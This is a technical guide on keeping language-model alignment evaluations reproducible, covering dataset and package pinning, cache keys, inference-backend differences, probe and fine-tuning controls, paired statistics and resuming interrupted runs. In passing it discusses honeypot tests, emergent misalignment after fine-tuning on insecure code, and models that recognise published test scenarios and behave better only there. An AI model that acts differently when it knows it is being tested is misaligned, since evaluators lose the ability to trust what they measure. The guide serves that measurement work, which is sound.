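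A task's data can also change while its task file stays the same. In LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, a task identifies its dataset by its name on the Hugging Face Hub or by a local path, and the owner of a Hub dataset can edit it. A team can keep the data fixed by passing a specific revision through the task's `dataset_kwargs` field, or by keeping its own copy and recording a hash. A copy also protects the team if the original disappears. HELM has had to disable a mathematics test after a copyright complaint and mirror the files for another test after it broke.

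Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, fixes to scorers and datasets raise only the last digit of the package version, and many programmers install such upgrades without checking. Pinning the package also doesn't pin its dependencies. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists only a minimum version for most of them, including 0.3.285 for Inspect, so someone who installs the same release six months later may get a newer Inspect with different built-in scorers.

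Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats two logs with the same task version as comparable, but this is only safe if the rest of the software also matches. The team therefore needs both a task version and a lock file, which lists the exact version of every installed package.

### Same recipe, different experiment

Batzner and colleagues tested how closely a local rerun matches HELM's published results. They ran three models from 2023, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks, for 42 comparisons. They used a hash of the prompt and the correct answer to match each question in the official records with the same question in the local ones, then compared the two scores. The matching worked in 39 comparisons and failed for all three models on Entity-Matching.

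Entity-Matching asks whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM builds a table of possible pairs with pandas, a Python library for tables, and draws 1,000 rows using a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked the same positions but different products. This small invented table shows the effect:

| Row | Older pandas | Newer pandas |
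|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera pair | Printer pair |
| 2 | Phone pair | Camera pair |
| 3 | Printer pair | Phone pair |

If the seed picks row 2, the older version tests the phones and the newer one tests the cameras. HELM also numbers its examples by position, so all 1,000 IDs matched even though none of the hashes did. A comparison by ID would have paired unrelated questions without raising an error. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by rebuilding the older software environment, which reproduced the official examples.

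If a prompt includes worked examples, changing one of them alters the prompt's hash for every question that uses it, even if the question itself is the same. A team should hash the question, the full prompt and the answer separately, as lm-evaluation-harness does, so it can tell which one changed.

On a test of reasoning in everyday language, the official Pythia records contained only empty answers, all with a score of 0. A local run using Transformers gave answers that were not empty, and some were correct. Nobody had specified a backend for the official run, so HELM had sent the requests to Together AI, a hosted service. The text it returned began with a line break, and the recipe set HELM to stop at the first line break, so HELM cut everything. The official score of 0 is therefore weak evidence about Pythia's reasoning. To find the backend, Batzner and colleagues had to go beyond their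 shared format to HELM's own files and source code.

WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, has a less dramatic mismatch. The scores agreed in 92.2% of cases for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. The recipe asks for five completions at a temperature of 1, so two runs will differ by chance. If a run has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

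p² + (1 − p)²

If p is about 4% for every question, the two runs agree on 92% of questions, mostly because both fail. But the runs also differ in the number of completions. The official files contain one per question instead of five, so the local model had more chances to be right. Suppose each completion has a 1.4% chance of being correct, and a question counts as right if any completion is. The official score would be 1.4% and the local score 6.8%, yet the two runs would still agree on about 92% of questions. Because agreement can be high even when the average score changes almost fivefold, a team should compare both.

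Smaller differences remained elsewhere, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether they came from the checkpoint, the precision, the tokeniser or the software that ran the model.

In all three cases, the recipe was the same and the experiment was not. These were simple tests with one question and one reply, and white-box and training-based experiments depend on more parts:

| Part | How it can change without changing the recipe | What to record |
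|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer uploads corrected files under the same name | Hash of the files |
| Tokeniser | A new special token shifts the positions that the probe averages | Hash of its files |
| Chat template | The marker that opens the model's turn appears or disappears | Hash of the exact text |
| Inference engine | A default sends the request to a different backend | Name, version and precision |
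| Hook library | An upgrade returns raw activations where it used to process them | Version and hook point |
| Training code | A new default drops the last incomplete batch, so 43 steps become 42 | Commit and lock file |

nnterp's load-time tests can catch some faults in hooks, but not a new template or a lost training step.

### Why a model's name is a poor cache key

A cache stores finished results under a key so that a program can reuse them. The simplest key is the model's name plus the prompt, but if two different systems have the same name, the cache can return one system's results for the other.

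A cache that identifies answers only by model name and prompt can return the wrong one. The problem is clearest with a steered model. If the team asks each broad question first without a steering vector and then with one, the cache returns the unsteered answer both times, and the team would conclude that steering has no effect. The same error can happen with a LoRA adapter, an 8-bit copy of the weights, or a repository whose chat template has changed.

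The key should instead be a hash of everything that the stored result depends on:

| Stored result | What its key should cover |
|---|---|
| A reply | Weights, adapter, precision, engine version, steering, input token IDs, generation settings, sample number |
| Averaged activations | The same model details and token IDs, plus layer, hook point and averaging rule |
| A fitted probe | The keys of its activations, the labels, the penalty λ and the fitting code |
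| A fine-tuned adapter | Base weights and the complete training specification, code and packages |

The input token IDs already reflect the tokeniser and the chat template, so a reply's cache key does not need to include either separately. The key needs the sample number when the temperature is above zero, because otherwise ten attempts at a honeypot would return the same reply ten times.

A probe's key contains the keys of its activations. If a new chat template changes the input tokens, the activations' keys change, and so does the probe's key, so the program refits the probe. A new grading prompt changes none of these, so the program can reuse the activations and the probe. Keys should leave out anything the result doesn't depend on. If vLLM played no part in training an adapter, including the vLLM version in the adapter's key would trigger six unnecessary training runs after an upgrade.

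Failures should stay out of the cache. lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.12 fixed code that stored missing replies, which could otherwise come back on every rerun.

A cache key covers only recorded settings, so it can't replace the random run ID that Batzner and colleagues use.

For a hosted model, the team can't compute a hash of the weights. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* warns that such models may differ from the published versions without notice. The best available key combines the most specific model name the service offers with the date of the run, and the team should let old entries expire. Hosted models can also become unavailable, as OpenAI's code-davinci-002 did in January 2024. The paper estimates that this made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce.

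### When a pinned tool blocks a new model

Pinning every package keeps results comparable, but it can prevent a team from running the models it wants to test. In April 2026, nnsight's vLLM backend worked with only one vLLM release, 0.15.1. Inference engines need code for each new architecture, so researchers could not use this backend to study a model that required a later vLLM release until nnsight's developers supported that release. A month later, lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.12 raised its minimum to vLLM 0.18, so a team could no longer install its vLLM backend and nnsight's in the same environment.

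The team can wait for the tool to support the new architecture, which may take weeks. It can also add the architecture to the old engine on its own, but this takes skill and creates a private version to maintain. If the model is small enough, the team can switch to another tool, such as plain hooks in Transformers. Switching is much easier if the task calls a small function for each backend, because only that function has to change.

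Running the harness and the engine in separate environments avoids the conflict between packages. The two can communicate over the network or through saved files. Each environment has its own lock file, so the team can upgrade one without changing the other.

I would pin every version during a round of tests and upgrade only between rounds. When a new model needs a newer engine, the team creates a second environment, runs an older model in both and then tests the new model in the second. It should keep the first as a container image, which includes the operating system's libraries as well as the Python ones. Even the image won't work forever, because old software may not run on new GPUs, and the saved outputs are then the only link to the old results.

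### Changing a standing experiment

Sooner or later the team will find a mistake in the experiment itself. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to keep results comparable after such a change. The team can rerun the older models on the new version, or it can run new models on the old version. The guide uses MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters machine-learning competitions, and whose time limit for each sample went up between versions 3-A and 4-B. These are its illustrative scores for valid submissions:

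| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

GPT-5 on version 4 scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-4o on version 3, but the gain is 3.1 or 3.5 points when both models are tested on the same version. The reported standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, so none of these gains is good evidence that GPT-5 is better.

Running new models on the old version preserves known mistakes and eventually becomes impossible, while rerunning every older model can take too much compute. A reference model is a cheaper compromise. The procedure has five steps:

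1. Raise the task's version and write down what changed and why.
2. Rerun the reference model on the old version with current software.
3. Run the reference model on the new version with the same software.
4. Run the new model on the new version, and report the reference model's gap between versions next to its score.
5. Keep the old results under the old version, unchanged.

Suppose the team raises the length limit in part (b) because it was cutting off long answers. It has two reference models, A and B, and a new model, C. These are invented rates of harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code:

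| Model | Version 1, saved result | Version 1, rerun now | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| B | 11.0% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| C | – | – | 9.0% |

Comparing C's result with A's saved one suggests a rise of 3.0 points. The reruns split that into three parts:

9.0 − 6.0 = (9.0 − 8.1) + (8.1 − 6.2) + (6.2 − 6.0)

C differs from A by 0.9 points, the longer limit accounts for 1.9, and the remaining 0.2 comes from software changes or chance. A significance test is needed to tell whether the 0.9-point difference is more than chance.

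Without step 2, the team could not separate the effect of the longer limit from that of software changes. In the HELM audit, software changes alone replaced every Entity-Matching question.

The team should not add 1.9 points to every old score. Model B's rate rose by only 0.3 points, perhaps because its answers were short enough to fit the old limit. Suppose an older model, D, has a saved rate of 7.0% and the team never ran it on version 2. Adding A's increase would put D at 8.9%, almost level with C, while adding B's would put it at 7.3%. If that difference matters, the team has to run D on version 2. The same problem was larger on MMLU, where switching harnesses lowered one model's score by 15 points and raised another's by almost 8.

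A reference model must also show the effect that the experiment measures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no significant emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, so it would probably score near zero on both versions, and the team would learn almost nothing about the change.

The work for each reference model depends on what changed. The counts below use the earlier design, with two trained arms, three seeds and three tests:

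| What changed | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|
| Grader or metric | Score the saved answers again |
| Probe penalty or layer rule | Refit on the saved averages |
| Broad questions or length limit | 7 evaluations per version |
| Training data or settings | Up to 6 training runs and 18 evaluations |

After a grading change, the team can usually rescore every old model with little work and skip the estimate. Training changes are the hardest to bridge because each new seed gives a different model. Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds on Llama-3.1-70B differed by about one point, so a gap of that size between two versions of the training recipe could come from the seeds alone. The team therefore needs to train several seeds with each version.

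All this requires the old version to stay installable. For Inspect Evals, the user finds the commit that introduced the new version and installs the commit before it. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-4o beat the median competitor in 45.5% of competitions on version 3-A and 59.1% on version 4-B, and attributes the rise to the longer time limit. The explanation is plausible, but each score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the gap is about three competitions out of 22.

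### When to retire an experiment

A team should stop running an experiment on new models if nearly all of them get the same score, if newer models no longer offer the access it needs, or if it has changed so often that no reference model has been run on both the first version and the latest. The team should keep the logs and give the replacement a new name. Deleting the code makes old results hard to check. For example, HELM 0.5.7 removed its numeracy test, so anyone who wants to repeat it needs an older release.

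Another reason is contamination, which occurs when test data enters a model's training set. HELM tracks this in a file called `contamination.yaml`, and Stanford CRFM says anyone who adds a test should list the models trained on it. The file is limited to what contributors know, and developers rarely publish their full training data. lm-evaluation-harness can optionally check test questions against training data, but this also requires data that outsiders can search.

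Contamination usually raises exam scores, but its effect on an alignment test is harder to predict. A model that has read about Anthropic's blackmail scenario may recognise it and behave well, or it may continue the story as published. Descriptions alone can change behaviour. The type-hints model from the first section was trained partly on documents that described how it would act during evaluation.

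The team can check for this by keeping some scenarios private. Suppose it writes 40 honeypots of similar difficulty, publishes 20 and keeps the other 20. The rates of misbehaviour below are invented:

| Model | Public scenarios | Private scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 12% | 13% |
| Trained after publication | 3% | 12% |

The older model's results show that the two sets are about equally difficult. The newer model misbehaves as often as the older one on the private set, so its 3% rate on the public scenarios is probably due to recognising them rather than behaving better. The team should retire the public set for models trained after its publication, but can still use it to compare older models.

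A team discloses its private scenarios to a third party whenever it tests a hosted model, and to the public if it publishes complete logs. HELM 0.5.5 added encryption for its stored copy of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, presumably to keep the questions out of future training data. A team that shares its transcripts could encrypt them too. It should also record the date each scenario became public, because outsiders can often check for contamination only by comparing that date with a model's training cutoff.

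## Telling a change in the model from a fault in the pipeline

Suppose the new model misbehaves on 100 of the team's 400 test prompts, and the previous model misbehaved on 80. The gap could come from a real difference between the models, the software that ran them, or chance. Keeping the prompts and the task version fixed removes two possible causes. The team should check the backend next, because a new architecture often forces them to upgrade or replace it.

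### How much the backend changes a score

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change when only the backend and its settings change. It tested three chat models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. The baseline called Hugging Face Transformers directly. Of the other four backends, Transformers' pipeline function and LangChain wrap the same code, while vLLM and Ollama are separate engines. The study repeated every test in four generation modes, from greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, to each backend's default settings.

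The table shows the average gap from the baseline under greedy decoding, with every metric on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 11 metrics differed significantly.

| Backend | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers pipeline | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0) |
| LangChain | 0.049 (6) | 0.002 (2) | 0.009 (8) |
| vLLM | 0.001 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.025 (10) |
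| Ollama | 0.055 (9) | 0.010 (4) | 0.011 (7) |

The pipeline function gave the same answers as the baseline, as it should, so the other gaps are unlikely to be measurement noise. LangChain also uses the same engine and weights, and Masoudian and colleagues attribute its gap to how it handles prompts. vLLM matched the baseline almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen.

The paper attributes the Qwen gap to vLLM's numerical code, but a mismatched repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, may explain it better. In the paper's list of default settings, Transformers takes a penalty of 1.1 from Qwen's configuration, while vLLM applies none. Neither backend applies one for Llama or Gemma. The listed settings for greedy decoding don't mention a penalty, so the two backends may have run Qwen differently. In the mode that fixed the penalty at 1.1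 everywhere, Qwen's average gap on factual benchmarks, across all backends, fell from 0.0168 to 0.0074. That mode also added random sampling, so the drop is only suggestive evidence that the penalty caused the gap.

Masoudian and colleagues computed the variance of the five backends' scores for each model and benchmark. The average variance rose from 0.00074 under greedy decoding to 0.00190 with default settings, so they attribute about 39% of the variability a user sees with default settings to the backend itself. The rest comes from sampling noise and from defaults such as the length limit, which was 16 new tokens in vLLM, 20 in Transformers and unlimited in Ollama. They caution that the 39% is not an exact causal split. They also tested only very small models and used vLLM 0.8.5, which is much older than the 0.18 that lm-evaluation-harness now requires.

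*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and vLLM 0.10.2. The biggest gap it found was 16.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Much of the gap came from two hidden defaults in Ollama, which added a start-of-sequence token to the prompt and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

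vLLM came much closer, within 0.4 points of Transformers on GSM8K for all five models. But on GPQA, which has only 198 questions, Qwen3 30B scored 45.5% in Transformers and 40.2% in vLLM. When Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimisations, such as reusing the computation for repeated prompt beginnings, some scores rose and others fell. No fixed correction would therefore work.

Safety results can also depend on the engine. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points across engines for the same DeepSeek model. A team that tested two models on different engines could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in safety training.

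### Checking the backend on the new model

A reference model can pass this check when the new model would not. In Masoudian and colleagues' tests, a team that used Llama or Gemma as its reference would have seen no difference between Transformers and vLLM, and would then have trusted the wrong scores for Qwen. The team should therefore run the new model itself on both backends, on a few hundred prompts:

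1. Send the same token IDs to both backends.
2. Use greedy decoding and write out every setting, including the repetition penalty and the length limit.
3. Compare the answers one by one as well as on average.

The last step matters because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Ollama and Transformers disagreed on 27% of the DeepSeek model's GSM8K answers, although their scores differed by only 16.6 points.

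The team should not expect perfect agreement. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's responses even under greedy decoding. Running Transformers twice with different batch sizes shows how much disagreement is normal. If the new model is too large to run in Transformers, the team can run the check on a smaller model from the same family. This is weaker evidence, but it still catches a wrong template or a hidden default.

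### Why a white-box null result is ambiguous

White-box experiments can fail without the visible traces, such as empty replies, that broken text experiments often leave. If a steering vector that made the old model more honest has no effect on the new one, the new model may not represent honesty along that direction, or the hook may be on the wrong layer or may never have run.

Probes have the same problem. An AUROC of 0.52 could mean that the layer contains no linear signal for deception, or that the code averaged the wrong tokens or attached labels to the wrong transcripts. The load-time checks in Dumas's nnterp library catch only some of these faults.

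The team therefore needs cases where it already knows the answer, both positive controls, where the effect must appear, and negative controls, where it must not.

### Controls for the probe

| Control | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the last layer's activations through the model's output stage | The next-token probabilities that the backend reports | Wrong layer number or shifted token positions |
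| Fit a probe for something obvious, such as whether the answer is in English or French | AUROC close to 1 | Mismatched labels or transcripts |
| Rerun the reference model | AUROC close to its saved value | A change in the pipeline |
| Shuffle all the labels and repeat the whole procedure | AUROC around 0.5 | Choosing the layer on the final test set |
| Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights | Well below the trained model's score | A probe that mostly reads the words in the transcript |

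The first three are positive controls and the last two are negative.

The random network has the same architecture as the model under test but has learned nothing. A probe can still have an AUROC above 0.5 on it, because the network's activations depend on which words are in the text. If deceptive transcripts contain more words such as "secret", a probe can pick that up from any network. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.91 on the trained model and 0.86 on the random one, most of its performance above chance doesn't depend on what the model learned.

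*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. Applying the comparison to probes eliminated some false discoveries and made the measured effects substantially smaller. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a substitute that needs less compute is a classifier that sees only the word counts of each transcript.

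Steering needs two negative controls. With a scale of 0, the steered model should give about the same greedy answers as the unsteered one. A random vector of the same norm should change the target behaviour less than the real vector. If both vectors change it equally, the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from steering it towards honesty.

### Controls for the fine-tune

The control arm trained on secure code, described earlier, is a negative control for part (b), and so is an untrained LoRA adapter. The adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and a backend that loads it should give the same answers as the base model.

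The team also needs a positive control, because insecure code had a consistent effect on only 2 of the 12 open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests. One option is to fine-tune the new model on harmful medical advice. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that this made both of his open models less aligned than training on correct advice did. If insecure code has no effect on the new model but harmful medical advice does, the training, the questions and the grader probably work. If neither has an effect, the team should look for a fault in the pipeline first.

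One common possibility is that the backend never applied the adapter. To check, the team can compute the log-probability of ten training answers in both the training program and the test backend. A backend that ignores the adapter will return the base model's values. A different chat template would also cause a mismatch.

A positive control can pass and still give false confidence. Kaplan fine-tuned one of the two, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. He then measured how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or influence that its task didn't need. The table gives the change, in percentage points, relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice:

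| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test easily detected the model trained on 100% harmful answers. It detected no change in the model trained on 75%, although that model was 30 points worse with reasoning off. A team should therefore include a weaker positive control, with an effect close to the smallest one it cares about, and run it with reasoning both on and off, because a null result in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

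Kaplan also asked each of 40 model set-ups every question twice and compared the two samples, whose true difference is zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 set-ups, as expected by chance. However, the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a team should run all arms of an experiment on the same server.

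Probes on fine-tuned models also need the control arm. In Kaplan's tests, training Qwen on correct advice shifted its probe reading for power-seeking, although its behaviour did not become less aligned. Harmful content added a further shift about half as large. Anyone who compared the harmful fine-tune only with the untouched model would have wrongly attributed most of the total shift to the harmful content.

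### Recording the outcome

A results table that shows 0 for a crashed run, a broken hook and a true null hides the difference that the controls revealed. The log should store the outcome as its own field:

| Outcome | Example | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to run | The engine does not support the new architecture | Nothing |
| Ran but the control failed | The probe scores 0.52, and the reference model has dropped from 0.96 to 0.55 | Nothing until the team fixes the fault |
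| Ran and found nothing | All controls pass, and the change is 0.4 points with a 90% interval from −2.1 to 2.9 | Any change is probably smaller than 2.9 points in these settings |
| Ran and found an effect | All controls pass, and the interval excludes zero | The effect is probably real |

A short function can assign the outcome:

```python
def outcome(run):
    if not run.completed:
        return "failed to run"
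    if not run.controls or not all(c.passed for c in run.controls):
        return "ran but the control failed"
    if run.interval.low <= 0 <= run.interval.high:
        return "ran and found nothing"
    return "ran and found an effect"
```

The check for an empty list is necessary because Python's `all` returns true for one, so a run with no controls would otherwise pass. The task should define each control's passing range before the run. A failed control must also invalidate results that look interesting, or the team will investigate only the results it dislikes.

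The bound in the third row follows Kaplan's method, which takes the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Without this bound, "found nothing" could describe either a precise test or one too small to find anything. With reasoning on, Kaplan could conclude that the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the control on self-interest. For some other comparisons, he could not rule out a change of 5 points with his 30 questions.

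### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Both models in the opening example answered the same 400 prompts, so the team should compare them prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old model misbehaved, c the number on which only the new one did, and n the total. The difference in rates and its standard error are

d = (c − b) / n

SE = √( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n

Suppose that, out of 400 prompts, both models misbehaved on 68, only the old one on 12 and only the new one on 32. The new model's misbehavior rate is 5 points higher, with a standard error of 1.6 points, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the team had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 2.9 points, and the difference could plausibly have been chance. The paired test is more precise because it removes the variation in prompt difficulty that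 affects both models.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons, and *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that applies such methods directly to output files from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Both also cover clustering, which matters when a team asks each question several times or in several wordings. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With m versions of each question and a correlation ρ between their answers, the variance grows by a factor of

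1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Kaplan used six wordings per question and found that the correlation between them increased the variance by a factor of up to three, which corresponds to ρ = 0.4. At that correlation, his 180 prompts gave about the same precision as 60 independent ones.

Even if nothing has changed, 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average. To account for this, Masoudian and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 · k/M. They reported only the first k results as significant.

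### Training runs and seeds

The paired test compares two particular models, but for a claim about the training recipe in part (b), each training run is only one data point. The standard error of the average rate over S training runs is

SE = √( (σ_b² + σ_w²) / S )

where σ_b is the standard deviation between seeds and σ_w² is the sampling variance within one run. For a rate p measured on n prompts, σ_w² is p(1 − p)/n.

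Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 20% and the seeds have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 400 prompts, σ_w is 2 points:

| Seeds | Prompts per run | σ_w | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 12 | 400 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

Using four times as many seeds halves the error, while using ten times as many prompts barely reduces it, because most of the variance comes from the seeds. The 95% confidence interval shrinks even more, from about ±16 points with 3 seeds to ±4 points with 12, because the team also has to estimate the spread from those runs.

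Comparing the recipe's effect on two models takes four averages, because each model needs a treated arm and a control arm. If each average has a standard error of 3.7 points, the standard error of the final comparison is 7.3 points. By Kaplan's rule, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors, which here is about 20 points. With 12 seeds per arm, the detectable change is about 10 points.

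The best split of compute depends on the price of a training run. If one run costs as much as R graded answers, the best number of prompts per run is

n = √( R · p(1 − p) / σ_b² )

For R = 2,000, this gives about 300 prompts. Three seeds with 4,000 prompts each would take the equivalent of 18,000 answers and leave an error of 3.5 points. With slightly less, the team could train seven seeds, test each on 400 prompts, and reduce the error to 2.4 points. The prompts still have to be varied, because every seed is tested on the same ones and adding seeds cannot correct for a narrow set.

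The 6-point spread is an assumption, and real spreads vary widely. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Kaplan's two Qwen models trained on 100% harmful advice differed by only 0.3 points with reasoning on. The team should therefore train its reference model with several seeds and use the measured spread to plan the rest.

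Internal measurements follow the same pattern. Kaplan found that two fine-tunes with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some internal traits, while resampling the test prompts changed the readings by 1–3%. For a probe on fine-tuned models, another training run is usually more informative than another thousand transcripts.

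## Running and maintaining the suite when a new model arrives

The team now has the task files, probe script, training specification and controls with known answers that it needs to test a new open-weight model. It still has to run them in an order that catches faults before the compute-heavy steps, and keep everything working between releases.

### The order of work

The team should first download one specific revision of the model and hash its weights, tokeniser and chat template, because every later record refers to these hashes. In its security guidance, the US Department of Energy recommends verifying the checksums or signatures of downloaded weights and preferring file formats that can't execute code when they load. New architectures need extra care because some come with their own Python code, which runs on the team's machines.

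Next, the harness compares the access each experiment needs with the access the backend offers, so the team knows before using a GPU which experiments it can run. The team then runs load-time tests and a familiar benchmark. According to *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding proposal from Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the benchmark collection of that name, users run the benchmarks to check that they have set up their infrastructure correctly for a new model. If the developer reports 85% on a mathematics test and the team gets 60%, the chat template or the length limit is a more likely cause than the model.

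The experiments then run in order of increasing compute. This illustrative schedule is for a 32-billion-parameter model and assumes one fine-tune takes 4 GPU-hours, all three tests on one model take 1 GPU-hour, and a shortened version of the tests for intermediate adapters takes a quarter of an hour.

| Step | Work | GPU-hours | Running total | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Hash the files | 0 | 0 | The hashes differ from the developer's |
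| 2. Access | Compare needs with what the backend offers | 0 | 0 | No backend can run the experiment |
| 3. Set-up | Load-time tests, a familiar benchmark, 300 prompts on two backends | 3 | 3 | A test fails or the backends disagree too often |
| 4. Text | All three tests on the untouched model | 1 | 4 | Many answers are cut off or ungraded |
| 5. Probe | Controls, the reference model, then the layer sweep | 3 | 7 | A control fails |
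| 6. Pilot | Fine-tune on insecure code at three learning rates | 13 | 20 | No rate reaches the 85% target |
| 7. Positive control | Fine-tune on harmful and on correct medical advice | 9 | 29 | The broad questions show no difference |
| 8. Full comparison | Five more fine-tunes, then tests of every saved adapter | 38 | 67 | – |

A failure at step 5 stops only the probe, since the fine-tunes in part (b) of the running example don't depend on it. Step 8 needs five fine-tunes instead of six because the pilot at the chosen learning rate also serves as the first seed of the insecure arm. Step 7 comes before step 8 so that the team learns after 9 GPU-hours, instead of 38, whether its positive control works.

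At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole schedule costs $134, so for a model of this size the team's time is the bigger expense. If GPU-hours grew in proportion to parameters, a 671-billion-parameter model would need about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,800. If the new architecture forces an upgrade of the training library, the team also has to fine-tune and test its older reference model again, which adds about 30 GPU-hours for a model of the same size.

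The stopping points don't depend on whether the new model looks misaligned. A team that stopped after one seed that showed no effect would bias its results, because it would keep running only the models that had already shown an effect. Different seeds can give different results, as they did for Llama-3.1-70B.

If a hosted version of the model works before the team's own engine supports the architecture, the team can run the text tests on the hosted version first. It should mark those results as provisional, because the host may use a different template or precision.

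### Resuming broken runs

Inspect can run all the text tests for one model as an eval set, which is a group of tasks that share a log directory:

```
inspect eval-set writes_insecure_code.py broad_questions.py truthful_qa.py \
    --model vllm-lens/some_lab/new-model-32b-instruct \
    --log-dir logs/new-model-round-4
```

According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, Inspect uses the directory to track finished work. It retries failed tasks up to ten times by default. If the run still fails, the team reruns the same command and Inspect continues from where it stopped. If the team adds a model to the command, Inspect runs only the missing combinations. The team can also tag inexpensive tasks as `light` and select only those for step 3.

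Repeating an `inspect eval-set` command does nothing once every task in its log directory is complete. If the team reruns its reference model in last season's directory to test a software upgrade, it will get last season's logs back, so each round needs a new directory. The team should also add `--no-retry-cleanup`, because Inspect by default deletes the logs of failed attempts after a successful retry, and failures in a honeypot may be informative.

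After a crash, eval sets automatically recover finished samples from Inspect's temporary database, but according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the database lasts only three days. A team that finds a Friday crash on Tuesday may have lost them. Some agent runs also hang, and a retry restarts the same samples and hangs again. The option `--incomplete-action error` records such samples as errors so that the run can finish, and `--incomplete-max` limits how many it can record this way, so that a run disrupted by a service outage isn't counted as complete.

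Long agent runs can also resume in the middle of a sample. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes periodic saves of the conversation and other agent state, chosen folders in the sandbox, and the event history. Inspect does not save running processes or open connections. If a model in a honeypot had started a background program before a crash, the program would be gone when the sample resumed, and the model might notice. A cautious team would flag resumed samples and check whether their results differ from the rest.

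METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on long tasks, uses this feature in Hawk, its evaluation platform. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* warns that an agent without checkpoint support silently produces no checkpoints, and recommends confirming on a short run that they appear. It also says that users can safely change the scorers and limits before resuming, but not the agent or the number of repeats. "Safe" here means that the run will load. Raising a token limit halfway through would let some samples use more tokens than others, so for a standing experiment it is still a change to the task.

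### What a training job has to save

Each training step depends on the one before it, so a resumed job needs everything that determines the next step. The trainer from the AI company Prime Intellect saves the model, the optimiser and learning-rate schedule states, and the number of steps, samples and tokens so far.

Losing the optimiser state does the least visible damage. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

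m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
change in weight = −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant, and m̂ and v̂ are the averages corrected for having started at zero. If a job resumes with empty averages, m̂ = g and v̂ = g² on the next step, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Normal steps are smaller because gradients from different batches partly cancel out in m. The job would run without an error, but in a 43-step fine-tune a few oversized steps could change the result.

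Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because one program generates the model's attempts while another trains on them. If the two resumed from different steps, the trainer could learn from attempts by an older version of the model. Prime Intellect saves both programs' progress. Its inference engine saves nothing, but reloads the right weights after a restart.

How often to save depends on how long saving takes and how often jobs crash. If a save takes δ minutes, the team saves every τ minutes, and crashes come every M minutes on average, the share of time lost is about

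δ/τ + τ/(2M)

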